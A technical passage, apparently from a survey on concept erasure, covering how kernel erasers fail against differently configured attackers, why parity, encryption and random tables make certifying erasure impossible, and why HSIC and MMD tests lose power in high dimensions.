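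The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of attackers trained on R after the pre-image step. Each row shows results for one kernel used for erasure, averaged over several settings. In the first column of results, the attacker used the same kernel and settings as the eraser. In the other columns, the attacker's settings were fixed in advance and, for kernels that have settings, differed from the eraser's. The MLP is a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units.

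| Eraser's kernel | Same kernel, same settings | Polynomial | RBF | Laplace | Linear | Sigmoid | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 55 | 49 | 97 |
| RBF | 69 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 59 | 49 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 61 | 49 | 97 |
| Linear | 54 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 54 | 49 | 97 |
| Sigmoid | 49 | 98 | 93 | 89 | 65 | 49 | 97 |
| Learned mixture | 69 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 57 | 49 | 97 |
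| Equal mixture | 49 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 58 | 49 | 97 |

The numbers in the polynomial, RBF, Laplace, sigmoid and MLP columns barely change from row to row, so the eraser's kernel had little effect on what these attackers recovered. Against the polynomial, RBF, Laplace and MLP attackers, a nonlinear kernel gave almost no more protection than the linear one. A polynomial eraser didn't even stop a polynomial attacker with different settings.

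The results in the first column are also weaker than they look, because they are averages of widely varying scores. With the RBF kernel, the matching attacker scored 49% at γ = 0.1 and 89% at γ = 0.2. With one group of third-degree polynomial settings, it scored 88% to 93%. Accuracy on the projected features had been at chance, so gender must have come back through the pre-image network or through the difference between the Nyström features and the exact kernel that the attackers used.

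The sigmoid attacker's 49% deserves little weight because this attacker is probably just a heavily regularised linear one. Its kernel is tanh(0.01·x·x′), which is almost exactly 0.01·x·x′ for vectors of about unit length.

The vectors did stay useful after erasure. Their correlation with human judgements of word similarity fell only from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. With an RBF eraser on BERT embeddings of the biographies, accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 76.9% to 74.2%. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the method does little damage to other information. That seems right, but gender could still be recovered 97% of the time, so these results don't show how much usefulness would be lost if it were actually removed.

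A test of word associations gave different results from the attackers. It measures whether male names are closer than female names to words for scientific as opposed to artistic fields. The score fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 for every kernel, including the linear one. By this test alone, all the erasers would appear to have made good progress.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether some kernel captures gender exhaustively, so that erasing gender in that kernel's feature space would stop every nonlinear attacker. None of the kernels they tried came close. Three years later, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) still described both gradient reversal and kernel extensions of linear methods as failing to remove concepts fully.

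### Why the protection does not transfer

A different kernel, or the same kernel with different settings, has different features. The features of (x·x′)² don't include x1 or x2 themselves, so an eraser that uses this kernel may not stop even a linear attacker. Raising the degree doesn't solve the problem, because distributions can differ even when their lower moments match. The normal and three-valued distributions from the previous section agree on their first five moments, so an eraser with a degree-five polynomial kernel has nothing to remove, but an attacker using an RBF kernel can still tell the groups apart.

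Even within a single feature space, a linear eraser removes only what a linear classifier could use. The groups N(0, I) and N(0, 4I) in two dimensions make this easy to calculate. Under the kernel (x·x′)², the features average (1, 0, 1) for women and (4, 0, 4) for men, so the eraser removes the direction (1, 0, 1), which carries the squared length of x. Two features remain:

(x1² − x2²)/√2 and √2·x1x2

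The two features average zero in each group, so no linear classifier on them beats a constant guess under log loss. But their squares sum to (x1² + x2²)²/2, so an attacker that squares and adds them recovers the length of x exactly and identifies the group 74% of the time, as often as before the erasure.

With the RBF kernel, the projected features retain even more information, because the feature vectors of any distinct points are linearly independent. Removing one direction can therefore make at most one pair of points indistinguishable. If X has a continuous distribution, Pφ(X) has exactly as much mutual information with C as X does. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* argues more generally that erasing linearly in a feature space guards only against attackers that are linear in that space, unless the features are roughly Gaussian.

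### Kernel erasers with near-closed forms

Two other kernel methods avoid the game altogether and solve an eigenvalue problem instead.

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, began with a linear method called SAL. It computes the cross-covariance matrix Ω between X and C, finds the directions of X that vary most with C by singular value decomposition, and projects out the top k. In the kernel version, kSAL, feature vectors take the place of X, and Ω may have infinitely many rows. Its singular vectors are still computable from n × n matrices. Let the columns of Φ be the training points' feature vectors, and let K_X and K_C be the kernel matrices of X and C. If K_C K_X v = τv for some vector v, then

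ΩΩᵀ(Φv) = Φ K_C K_X v = τ(Φv)

so Φv is one of the directions to remove. No gradient descent is involved. Once k covers every direction with a nonzero singular value, the remaining features have no covariance with C on the training data.

On GloVe, linear SAL behaved much like other linear erasers. After it removed two directions, a linear classifier's accuracy fell to 50.2%, but nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender after it had removed 30. One direction should be enough for a binary concept and centred data, so the vectors probably weren't centred. With kSAL and k = 2, accuracy fell to 50.2% for the linear kernel, 44.5% for the polynomial and 50.2% for RBF. The 44.5% still leaves gender partly predictable, because an attacker that reversed its answers would be right 55.5% of the time. On a balanced test set of about 4,500 words, that is more than seven standard errors above one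 half.

These attackers worked with the eraser's own features, so their scores can be compared with the 50.59% that Ravfogel and colleagues measured before the pre-image step. kSAL has no such step, so each text remains a list of kernel coordinates, and any later classifier must accept that format. The method is also slow. Shao and colleagues limited training to 15,000 examples, which took about five hours on one processor.

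On the biographies, polynomial kSAL reduced the gap between women's and men's rates of correct classification from 0.33 to 0.25 without lowering accuracy. RBF kSAL widened the gap from 0.23 to 0.31 and raised accuracy from 61% to 68%. Shao and colleagues didn't expect this result and suspect overfitting. They state that their method removes information only with respect to a specific class of classifiers.

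Sadeghi and colleagues optimise utility and erasure together. Each coordinate of their R is a weighted sum of kernel values, Rⱼ = Σᵢ θⱼᵢ k(xᵢ, X). They measure leakage as

Dep(R, C) = Σⱼ Σ_β Cov(Rⱼ, β(C))²

where β runs over a basis of nonlinear functions of C. HSIC would also apply nonlinear functions to R. But R is itself the output of a kernel function, and stacking another kernel on top would rule out a closed form, so they leave R as it is.

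The encoder maximises (1 − λ)·Dep(R, Y) − λ·Dep(R, C), subject to its coordinates being uncorrelated with unit variance, apart from a small regularisation term. Both measures are quadratic in the weights θ, and so is the constraint. The problem therefore reduces to a generalised eigenvalue problem:

[(1 − λ)·A_Y − λ·A_C] u = τ·B u

Here A_Y and A_C hold the squared covariances of X's features with Y and with C, and B holds the features' own covariance plus the regularisation. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues give the best encoder of this form, with no risk of a poor local optimum. The best number of dimensions for R is the number of eigenvalues that aren't negative. As λ approaches 1, only directions with no measured dependence on C remain.

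With probability at least 1 − δ, the best value of the objective on n training examples differs from its best value on the population by at most rM·√(log(6/δ)/(0.22²·n)), plus a term of order 1/n. Here r is the number of dimensions and M is a bound on the squared coordinates. For r = M = 1, δ = 0.05 and n = 100,000, the main term is about 0.03. But this bound applies only to the objective, which contains Dep rather than the leakage to arbitrary attackers.

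Dep = 0 implies full independence only if R and β(C) are jointly Gaussian, because only then does zero covariance rule out every other dependence. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that this condition holds approximately, since low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data tend to look normal. They also report that Dep closely tracked a fuller kernel measure in their experiments. They acknowledge that if normality fails, Dep = 0 guarantees only that the mean of R is the same for every value of C.

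The Gaussian assumption can't hold exactly for a binary concept, since a variable with two values is never Gaussian. Every function of a binary C is a constant plus a multiple of C, so Dep(R, C) is zero exactly when the two group means of R are equal. This is LEACE's condition applied to the output of a nonlinear encoder. Equal means would imply independence if R were Gaussian in each group with the same covariance. Approximate normality alone isn't enough, because both groups can be normal and still have different covariances.

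### What a failed attack shows

When an attacker predicts C from R, the best possible attacker does at least as well. If two groups are equally common and some attacker is right with probability a, then

I(R;C) ≥ 1 + a·log₂ a + (1 − a)·log₂(1 − a)

A trained attacker's accuracy gives a lower bound on leakage, never an upper bound. Apart from sampling error, 97% accuracy proves a leak of at least 0.8 bits, while 50% accuracy gives only the trivial bound of zero. In Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment experiment, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 56.0% to 59.7% as the attacker and its data changed, and nothing suggests that 59.7% is the maximum.

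A failed attack by a neural network doesn't even rule out success by another classifier in the same function class. Logistic regression is different because its training problem is convex, so if it can't lower the log loss, no other linear predictor can on the same data. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary and their later attacker had the same architecture, so when the adversary scored 49.0%, its function class already contained a classifier that scored 56.0%.

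## Labels hidden by parity, encryption or a random table

Elazar and Goldberg exposed the remaining leak by training a second attacker, but a second attacker can also miss a leak. R can determine C completely while every attacker that researchers are likely to try does no better than chance. This happens when C is the parity of several coordinates of R, when R contains an encrypted copy of C, or when a random table links the two. These constructions are artificial, but a guarantee against every attacker has to cover them.

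### Parity

Suppose R has three coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. C is "woman" when their product is +1 and "man" when it is −1. The eight possible vectors split as follows:

| Women | Men |
|---|---|
| (+, +, +) | (−, −, −) |
| (+, −, −) | (−, +, +) |
| (−, +, −) | (+, −, +) |
| (−, −, +) | (+, +, −) |

In each column, every coordinate is positive twice and negative twice, so both groups have mean zero. The product of any two coordinates is also positive twice and negative twice, so both covariance matrices are the identity. LEACE and QLEACE therefore leave R unchanged. No function of two coordinates helps predict the label, because each of the four sign combinations appears exactly once per column. A classifier that multiplies all three coordinates is still always right.

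The same holds when C is the product of k random signs. Given the values of any k − 1 of them, the last is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and so is the product. Any function of fewer than k signs is therefore independent of C. Polynomials of degree below k are also uncorrelated with C, because the square of a sign is 1 and each term reduces to a multiple of a product of fewer than k different signs. The earlier example of four clusters in four quadrants, where linear guardedness failed, is the case k = 2.

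Someone who knows which k coordinates determine C can erase it by deleting any one of them, which leaves the rest of R intact and fully independent of C. Finding those coordinates is the hard part. If R consists of 768 random signs and C is the product of ten of them, an attacker who doesn't know which ten has about 1.9 × 10²² possible sets to consider.

Many learning methods use data only through averages, such as covariances or the gradient of a loss. Michael Kearns formalised them in 1993 as statistical-query learners and showed that they can't learn parities efficiently. The learner chooses a function q(R, C) with values between −1 and 1 and receives its average to within an error τ. An average over 10,000 samples has an error of about 0.01, so τ = 0.01 is realistic.

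Let C be +1 for women and −1 for men. Any such q equals a(R) + C·g(R) for some functions a and g with values between −1 and 1. The average of a(R) doesn't depend on the hidden set, so only the average of C·g(R) can help, and this is the correlation of g with the product of the hidden signs. Products over different sets are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² = 10,000 sets can therefore have a correlation larger than 0.01 in size. Zero is an acceptable answer for every other set, so it rules out at most those 10,000. Ruling out 1.9 × 10²² sets takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ queries.

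Gradient descent on a whole dataset comes close to this model, since each entry of the gradient is an average over the data. A network with a million weights uses a million such averages per step, so the bound corresponds to roughly 2 × 10¹² steps. The bound doesn't strictly apply to trained networks, which usually learn from small batches of individual examples. It also depends on k. For k = 3 there are only 75.2 million sets, and a computer can try them all.

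Yet an attacker who suspects a parity can find ten hidden signs almost instantly. If the signs are coded as 0 and 1, parity is a sum modulo 2, so each labelled example gives one linear equation in 768 unknowns, which record whether each coordinate belongs to the hidden set. About 780 examples are almost always enough for Gaussian elimination to find the set. The bound on queries doesn't apply because elimination uses individual examples instead of averages. Elimination fails if a tenth of the labels are wrong, because the equations then contradict one another, and nobody knows a fast alternative when the hidden set is large.

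### Encryption

Unlike a parity, which any attacker who thinks of it can undo, encryption protects C even from attackers who know exactly how the encoder works, as long as they lack the key.

RSA, a widely used encryption method, uses a public exponent e and a large public number N that is the product of two secret primes. To store C, an encoder draws a random number u below N that is odd for women and even for men. It outputs R = uᵉ mod N, the remainder of uᵉ after division by N. Anyone with the secret exponent d can recover u as Rᵈ mod N and check whether it is odd. With the toy values N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the number u = 5 becomes 125 mod 33 = 26, and 26⁷ mod 33 = 5. When N has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to recover u on an ordinary computer without d. Cryptographers have proved that guessing u's parity noticeably better than chance would be as hard as recovering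 u itself.

The map from u to R is one-to-one, so I(R;C) equals the full entropy of C, and decryption leaves it unchanged. Usable information rises, as in the encryption example from Xu and colleagues mentioned earlier. If V is a class of ordinary language-processing functions, t the decryption step and I_V the leakage to attackers in V, then

I_V(t(R) → C) > I_V(R → C) ≈ 0

Usable information also depends on direction, whereas mutual information is the same both ways. Computing R from u is easy but computing u from R is hard, so u gives far more usable information about R than R gives about u.

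Whether encryption guards C depends on what V contains. Decryption with the right key is a fast computation, and a large enough neural network could carry it out with the key stored in its weights. If V contains all networks of that size, its best member predicts C perfectly, so R doesn't guard C against V. Encryption still stops attackers who have to search for the right classifier, but it doesn't erase C, since anyone who later obtains the key can decrypt every vector already in circulation.

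Xu and colleagues found that the choice of attacker also mattered, though less, in three standard fairness datasets. Representations that hid an attribute from one type of neural network usually leaked more of it to other types.

Restricting the attacker has a benefit, though: leakage becomes measurable. Suppose the log-probabilities that classifiers in V assign never exceed B in absolute value. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the usable information computed from N samples differs from its true value by at most

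4·ℜ + 2B·√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

Here ℜ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random noise on N samples. If no classifier gives a probability below 1%, B is about 4.6. For the 397,340 biographies and δ = 0.025, the second term is then about 0.06 bits. For linear predictors with bounded weights, the whole error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For neural networks, the formula requires the network in the class that performs best on the sample, and training may not find it.

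If V contains every function, the first term never shrinks, because some function fits any labels at all on a set of distinct points.

### A random table

Let R be one of m equally likely codes, and let a table give each code a label C, set by a separate fair coin toss. R then determines C completely, so an attacker who has the table is always right. Customer numbers are similar. A number means nothing by itself, but anyone with the company's register can look up the customer's gender.

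In truly erased data, the codes are also equally likely, but a fresh coin toss decides each person's label instead of the table. The two cases can differ only when a code repeats, because the table gives it the same label each time and fresh tosses may not. If all the codes in a sample are different, the labels are independent coin tosses in both cases, so no one can tell from the sample which case produced it, even with unlimited computing power.

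A sample of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair shares a code with probability 1/m. Therefore

P(some code repeats) ≤ n(n − 1)/(2m)

For n = 10,000 and m = 10¹², this is about 0.00005. A small representation can have that many codes, since 40 coordinates with two values each give 1.1 × 10¹².

Now take any certifier, meaning any procedure that looks at the sample and either passes R as erased or rejects it. Suppose it wrongly passes leaking data at most 5% of the time, whatever distribution the data come from. It must achieve this for each leaking table, and so also on average over random tables. (A few tables give every code the same label and leak nothing, but their share is far too small to matter.) Erased data look the same unless a code repeats, so

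P(pass | erased) ≤ P(pass | random table) + P(repeat) ≤ 0.05 + 0.00005

The certifier passes truly erased data at most about 5.005% of the time. A procedure that ignores the data and passes 5% of all representations at random does almost as well. Tolerating some leakage doesn't help, because a random table leaks almost exactly one bit, so the limit applies even to a certifier that only has to distinguish complete erasure from complete leakage.

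More data doesn't help either when R is continuous. We can divide the space into m regions that are equally likely to contain R, and use a random table to label each region. For any sample size n, a large enough m makes repeated regions as unlikely as we like, so the limit is 5%.

Valid independence tests still exist. A permutation test compares the measured dependence between R and C with the dependence after shuffling the labels. On erased data, it raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution. (No useful test has even this guarantee for independence given a continuous third variable.) But certification needs a limit on how often the test misses leaks, which a low false-alarm rate doesn't provide.

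### Estimating the best attacker's error

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach. If the genders are equally common, it is ½ − TV/2, so it equals ½ exactly when R is independent of C. A reliable estimate of the Bayes error would therefore show whether erasure had worked.

*Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* (Antos, Devroye and Györfi, 1999) proves that no estimate of the Bayes error has a guaranteed rate of convergence. For any method of estimating it from n samples, and any sequence of positive numbers aₙ that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution, with R taking whole-number values, for which the expected error of the estimate is at least aₙ for infinitely many n. The sequence could be 1/ln ln n, which is still 0.3 at a trillion samples.

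In the random-table argument, the table can grow with the sample, whereas here a single distribution, fixed in advance, repeatedly defeats the method as the sample grows. One can picture it as a mixture of ever larger tables, so that some of the data always come from tables too large for the sample. The theorem still allows eventual success. Some classifiers, such as nearest-neighbour rules that use a suitably growing number of neighbours, approach the Bayes error under every distribution, but no single sample size is large enough for all distributions.

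*The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error* (Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues, 2003) finds the same obstacle when the attacker is scored by squared error, which is an equally strict test for a binary C. Its estimators, like the Bayes error estimator in *Learning to Benchmark* (2019), rely on smoothness assumptions that a random table badly violates.

Another impossibility result matters much less for erasure. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that if a lower bound on mutual information holds with 99% confidence for every distribution, then its value on N ≥ 50 samples is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) with probability at least 0.96. The proof also depends on repeats. It replaces the rare values of a variable with equally likely ones, whose number is proportional to N². This caps the entropy, but repeats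 among the new values remain so unlikely that the N samples rarely reveal the replacement.

For N = 10,000, the limit is 23.4 nats. A binary C has an entropy of at most 0.69 nats, and even a concept that identified one person among everyone alive would have at most about 22.8.

The result also limits only how confidently one can claim that mutual information is large, whereas certifying erasure requires showing that it is small. An attacker's accuracy already gives lower bounds, but the random table rules out useful upper bounds. A procedure whose upper bound holds with 95% confidence for every distribution can return a bound noticeably below one bit on truly erased data only about 5% of the time.

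### Attackers who have only samples

An attacker can't learn the table either. After 10,000 labelled examples, the attacker knows at most 10,000 of the 10¹² labels. The probability that a new person's code appeared in those examples is at most 10⁻⁸, and if it didn't, the attacker has to guess.

*Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2020) proves a general version of this. It scores an attacker by how much more often it answers "woman" for one group than for the other, so the best attacker's score is TV. For any deterministic encoder and any way of learning an attacker from n samples, the learned attacker's score falls short of the best one by at least (1 − 1/I)ⁿ on average, in the worst case over distributions. Here I is the chi-squared mutual information between X and R, a variant of mutual information that gives more weight to rare codes. For m equally likely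 codes, I = m − 1, so the shortfall in the running example is at least 0.99999999 out of a possible 1. The paper treats this as a problem for auditors, whose measurements come out far too low, but it is equally a problem for attackers with the same amount of data.

The reply is right about the table, but it gives no general guarantee. An attacker may have far more data than the auditor, or may get the table from another source, such as the customer register. Some hidden labels also take few examples to uncover. An attacker who thinks to look for a parity can find it with about 780 examples, while an auditor who trains neural networks on the same examples would probably find nothing.

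A recent guarantee depends on the same gap between the best attacker and a trained one. FRG, the method in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), lets the user choose a limit ε on the difference between groups and a permitted probability of exceeding it. FRG trains an encoder and then an adversary on one part of the data. It then uses held-out data to compute an upper confidence bound on the difference that this adversary achieves, and returns no solution if the bound exceeds ε.

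On three datasets, with a permitted failure rate of 10%, FRG's representations stayed within ε in at least 90% of trials. Several earlier methods failed more often, particularly when the task was to predict the sensitive attribute itself. But the proof assumes an optimal adversary, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their trained adversary only approximates one. If a random table hid the labels, the trained adversary would score at chance, and unless ε was very small, the test would usually pass a representation that reveals C completely.

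### Limiting what R can encode

The random table hides the label because R can take more values than anyone can sample. A designer can prevent this by choosing an eraser that limits R to fewer values, without assuming anything about the data.

One way is to add noise. If the vectors have length at most L and Gitiaux and Rangwala add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate, a suitable attacker learned from n₀ people in one group and n₁ in the other falls short of the best one, on average, by at most

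2·exp(L²/(2σ²))·(1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

The noise blurs nearby codes together, so random labels average out. The bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but it loosens quickly as the noise gets weaker. With 5,000 people in each group, it is 0.09 for σ = L, 0.42 for σ = L/2 and more than 1 for σ = L/3, where it rules nothing out. In 768 dimensions, noise with σ = L is typically about 28 times as long as the longest vector it hides. Gitiaux and Rangwala found no strong evidence on their own benchmarks that smoothing significantly worsened the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

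*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) instead allows R only a small number of codes. A decision tree sorts people into k cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same R. An exact binomial confidence interval then bounds each group's share of a cell. Since the best attacker guesses the group that is overrepresented in each cell, summing over the cells gives a certificate that holds with 95% confidence against every classifier, assuming only independent samples. The best accuracy was up to 1.5 percentage points below that of a classifier trained on the original features, and the certificates were loose. For one representation of patient records, the certificate limited the difference between age groups in positive predictions to 39.1 points, while the measured difference was 26.2. For representations reused on new tasks, one certificate was 73 points although the measured difference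 was at most 20. R also keeps little of a rich input such as a BERT embedding, because a tree with 1,000 leaves preserves fewer than ten bits of X.

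## Measuring dependence in hundreds of dimensions

FARE can issue a certificate because it reduces R to a small number of codes. The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) measures dependence without that reduction. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if R and C are independent, so a value of zero would rule out a leak to any attacker. *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) argued that independence tests based on HSIC do not suffer from slow learning rates. Estimates of HSIC do converge quickly, but a good estimate can still fail to reveal a leak when R has hundreds of dimensions.

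### From witness functions to one number

HSIC extends covariance to nonlinear functions. A kernel k defines a space of functions, built from weighted sums of k(·, x) for different points x. Each function has a norm, which is large if the function changes sharply over short distances. The witness functions are the function f of R and the function g of C, each with norm 1, that have the largest covariance Cov(f(R), g(C)). They are called witnesses because a nonzero covariance between them proves that R and C are dependent. Further pairs, each orthogonal to the earlier ones, capture other forms of dependence. HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances over all pairs.

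A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different average feature vectors. The Gaussian (RBF) kernel is characteristic, but (x·x′)² isn't, because its average feature vectors contain only second moments. If the kernels for R and C are both characteristic, HSIC is zero exactly when R and C are independent. For gender, a kernel that equals 1 when two labels match and 0 otherwise is enough. When women and men are equally common, HSIC is then one eighth of the squared distance between the two groups' average feature vectors. Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD.

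The usual estimate from n people is

HSIC ≈ trace(KHLH)/n²

where K holds the kernel values between the vectors, L holds those between the labels, and H = I − 11ᵀ/n subtracts averages. For a small example, put two women at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and two men at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Let k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2γ²)), with the bandwidth γ set to 1.70. The kernel is then 1 between a point and itself, ½ between neighbouring corners and ¼ between opposite corners:

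| K | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | ¼ | ½ | ½ |
| (−1, −1) | ¼ | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| (1, −1) | ½ | ½ | 1 | ¼ |
| (−1, 1) | ½ | ½ | ¼ | 1 |

The matrix HLH has ½ for each same-gender pair and −½ for every other pair. The same-gender entries of K add up to 5 and the others to 4, so the trace is ½·5 − ½·4 = ½, and the estimate is ½/16 = 1/32. With the linear kernel x·x′, the estimate would be zero, since both groups have mean zero.

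If these four points are the whole population, the true HSIC is 1/32, which correctly shows that R and C are dependent. But an estimate of 1/32 from a sample of these four points is no evidence of dependence. The estimate is positive even for unrelated labels, because every point counts as similar to itself and shares its own label. In a permutation test, the actual labels give the lowest possible value, since giving the same label to two neighbouring corners instead would raise the estimate to 3/32.

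### A precise estimate of a shrinking number

HSIC is easy to estimate in any dimension. With a Gaussian kernel, every feature vector has length 1, so the average of n of them has an expected squared distance of at most 1/n from its true value, whatever the dimension of R. *The Minimax Rate of HSIC Estimation for Translation-Invariant Kernels* (Kalinke and Szabó, 2024) proves that, over any class of distributions that includes the Gaussians, no estimator of the square root of HSIC has a worst-case error that shrinks faster than 1/√n. For Gaussian kernels of fixed bandwidth, the constant in front of 1/√n in the paper's bound shrinks exponentially with dimension, so the bound doesn't imply that estimation gets harder as dimension grows.

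However, the true value can also shrink as the dimension grows, even if the leak stays equally useful to an attacker. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) separated these two effects in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*. They argued that people had mistaken accurate estimation for power, the probability that a test detects a real difference. Testing whether a Gaussian's mean is zero is easier than estimating the mean, but they found that this does not hold for kernel statistics.

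They also objected to how earlier simulations had chosen their examples. Suppose both groups are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and the women's mean is at the origin. If the men's mean is (1, 0, …, 0), the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the groups, which is the average log ratio of their densities, is ½ in every dimension, so by that measure the problem stays equally hard. If the men's mean is (1, 1, …, 1), the divergence is d/2 and grows with the dimension d. An earlier study had used the second mean and found that dimension hardly mattered. Reddi and colleagues proposed keeping the divergence constant as the dimension grows, or the mutual information in tests of independence.

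Under this rule, the tests' power fell as dimension increased in all four of their simulations. Two of them compared groups with different means, using Gaussian distributions in one simulation and Laplace distributions in the other. The third compared Gaussian groups that differed in the variance of one coordinate. The fourth used distance correlation, a related measure built from pairwise distances, on Gaussian vectors with four or eight nonzero correlations. Correcting the bias of distance correlation made its value more accurate but didn't increase the test's power.

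For the shifted Gaussians, they derive the approximation

MMD² ≈ ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / [γ²·(1 + 2σ²/γ²)^(d/2+1)]

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the group means and σ² is the variance of each coordinate. If γ stays fixed, MMD² falls exponentially with d. If γ grows like σ√d, it falls only like 1/d. In the example with a shift of 1, MMD² is 0.033 for ten dimensions and 0.00048 for 768, with γ = √d. An attacker who looks at the first coordinate is right 69% of the time in both cases.

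Noise in the estimate shrinks too, but more slowly. With 100 people per group, MMD² is about ten times the standard deviation its unbiased estimate would have if the groups were identical. In 768 dimensions it is 1.3 times, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the shift only a little more than a third of the time. For this example the ratio is roughly n/√(8d), where n is the number of people per group and d is the number of dimensions, so n must grow like √d to keep the same power. A statistic whose computing time grows only linearly with n needs more data. *On the High Dimensional Power of a Linear-Time Two Sample Test* finds that, at a constant signal-to-noise ratio, its power tends to one if the sample grows faster than the dimension. These requirements are modest. With 5,000 people per group, the quadratic-time test almost never misses this shift.

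### The bandwidth decides which leaks are visible

A common rule, the median heuristic, sets γ to the median distance between data points, which is proportional to √d here. In simulations by Reddi and colleagues, this rule gave the highest power for shifted Gaussians, but larger bandwidths gave higher power for shifted Laplace distributions.

Detecting differences in spread requires a smaller bandwidth. The table compares two leaks in 768 dimensions, with 5,000 people per group. In one, the men's first coordinate has mean 1 instead of 0. In the other, it has variance 4 instead of 1, and an attacker who looks at that coordinate is right 66% of the time. "Ratio" is MMD² divided by the standard deviation of its estimate when there is no leak. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags a leak when this ratio is above about 1.6.

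| Bandwidth γ | Shifted mean: MMD² | Ratio | Larger variance: MMD² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 31 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5.6 |
| 27.7 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 64 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.55 |
| 768 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0007 |

The test detects the larger variance only about one time in seven at γ = 27.7 (√768), but almost always at γ = 5.3, even though MMD² is hundreds of millions of times smaller there. The size of MMD² or HSIC therefore means little without the noise level for the same kernel, and comparing values across bandwidths is pointless.

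The reason is that a Gaussian kernel with a large bandwidth is almost linear. It can be written as

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x‖²/(2γ²)) · exp(−‖x′‖²/(2γ²)) · exp(x·x′/γ²)

In this example, the vectors' lengths hardly vary, so the first two factors are nearly constant. At γ = 27.7 the exponent x·x′/γ² is typically about 0.04, so the last factor is close to 1 + x·x′/γ². The test therefore mostly compares group means, which LEACE has already made equal. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) reports a similar failure for a test of independence between two high-dimensional vectors, which has trivial power when the vectors are nonlinearly dependent but their coordinates are uncorrelated.

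One can choose the bandwidth on half the data and test on the other half, or try several bandwidths and correct for the number of attempts. Either approach can detect the leak only if at least one candidate kernel reveals it at the available sample size. No Gaussian bandwidth does so for the parity labels of the previous section. If R consists of 768 random signs and C is the product of three of them, the best bandwidth gives a ratio of only 0.4 with 5,000 people per group. Reliable detection takes about 40,000 people per group, or nearly 10¹² if C is the product of ten signs.

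### Estimating whole distributions

A more ambitious approach is to estimate the density of R in each group and compare the two, but this needs far more data. Suppose the density has two bounded derivatives, and we estimate it at a point by counting the data within a distance h. Averaging over this ball causes an error proportional to h², and random sampling adds an error proportional to 1/√(n·h^d). Balancing them gives a total error of order n^(−2/(d+4)), which is n^(−1/386) for d = 768. Halving the first error requires shrinking h by a factor of √2, which shrinks the ball's volume by a factor of 2³⁸⁴. Halving the second requires four times as many points in each ball. Halving the total error therefore requires 2³⁸⁶, or about 10¹¹⁶, times as much data.

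A better estimator can't avoid this. The squared error in estimating a β-smooth density has the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)), as Hütter and Rigollet (2019) note in *Minimax estimation of smooth optimal transport maps*. This rate is minimax, meaning that no estimator has a better worst-case rate over densities of that smoothness. But if R is known to be Gaussian in each group, means and covariances are enough to estimate its density.

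Hütter and Rigollet's own subject is the optimal transport map, which an oracle eraser could use to give men's vectors exactly the women's distribution even if neither is Gaussian. They assume that one distribution has a density bounded above and away from zero on a cube, and that the map is the gradient of a convex function, with derivatives also bounded above and away from zero. If the map is α-smooth, the best possible worst-case squared error, up to logarithmic factors, is of order

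n^(−2α/(2α−2+d))

For α = 2 and d = 768, halving the error (not the squared error) takes 2³⁸⁵ times as much data. For α = 1, which assumes no smoothness beyond the basic assumptions, it takes 2⁷⁶⁸ times as much. Reaching a squared error of order 1/√n would require α = 383. This rate doesn't apply to QLEACE's maps because they are affine and have far fewer unknowns.

Neural estimators of mutual information avoid estimating each density separately. MINE and a related method called NWJ train a network to approximate the ratio between the joint density of two variables and the product of their separate densities. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that even if the network has learned the exact ratio, the variance of the NWJ estimate from n samples is at least

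(e^I − 1)/n

where I is the true mutual information in nats. MINE has the same limit for large n. Contrastive predictive coding, another estimator, has lower variance but can never return more than ln n.

This exponential growth doesn't prevent us from measuring a leak of gender, because a binary concept carries at most ln 2 nats, which keeps the lower bound on the variance at or below 1/n. The growth does matter when we measure utility as I(R;X). If R keeps 50 bits of X, e^I is about 10¹⁵, and we would need about that many samples to bring the bound down to 1.

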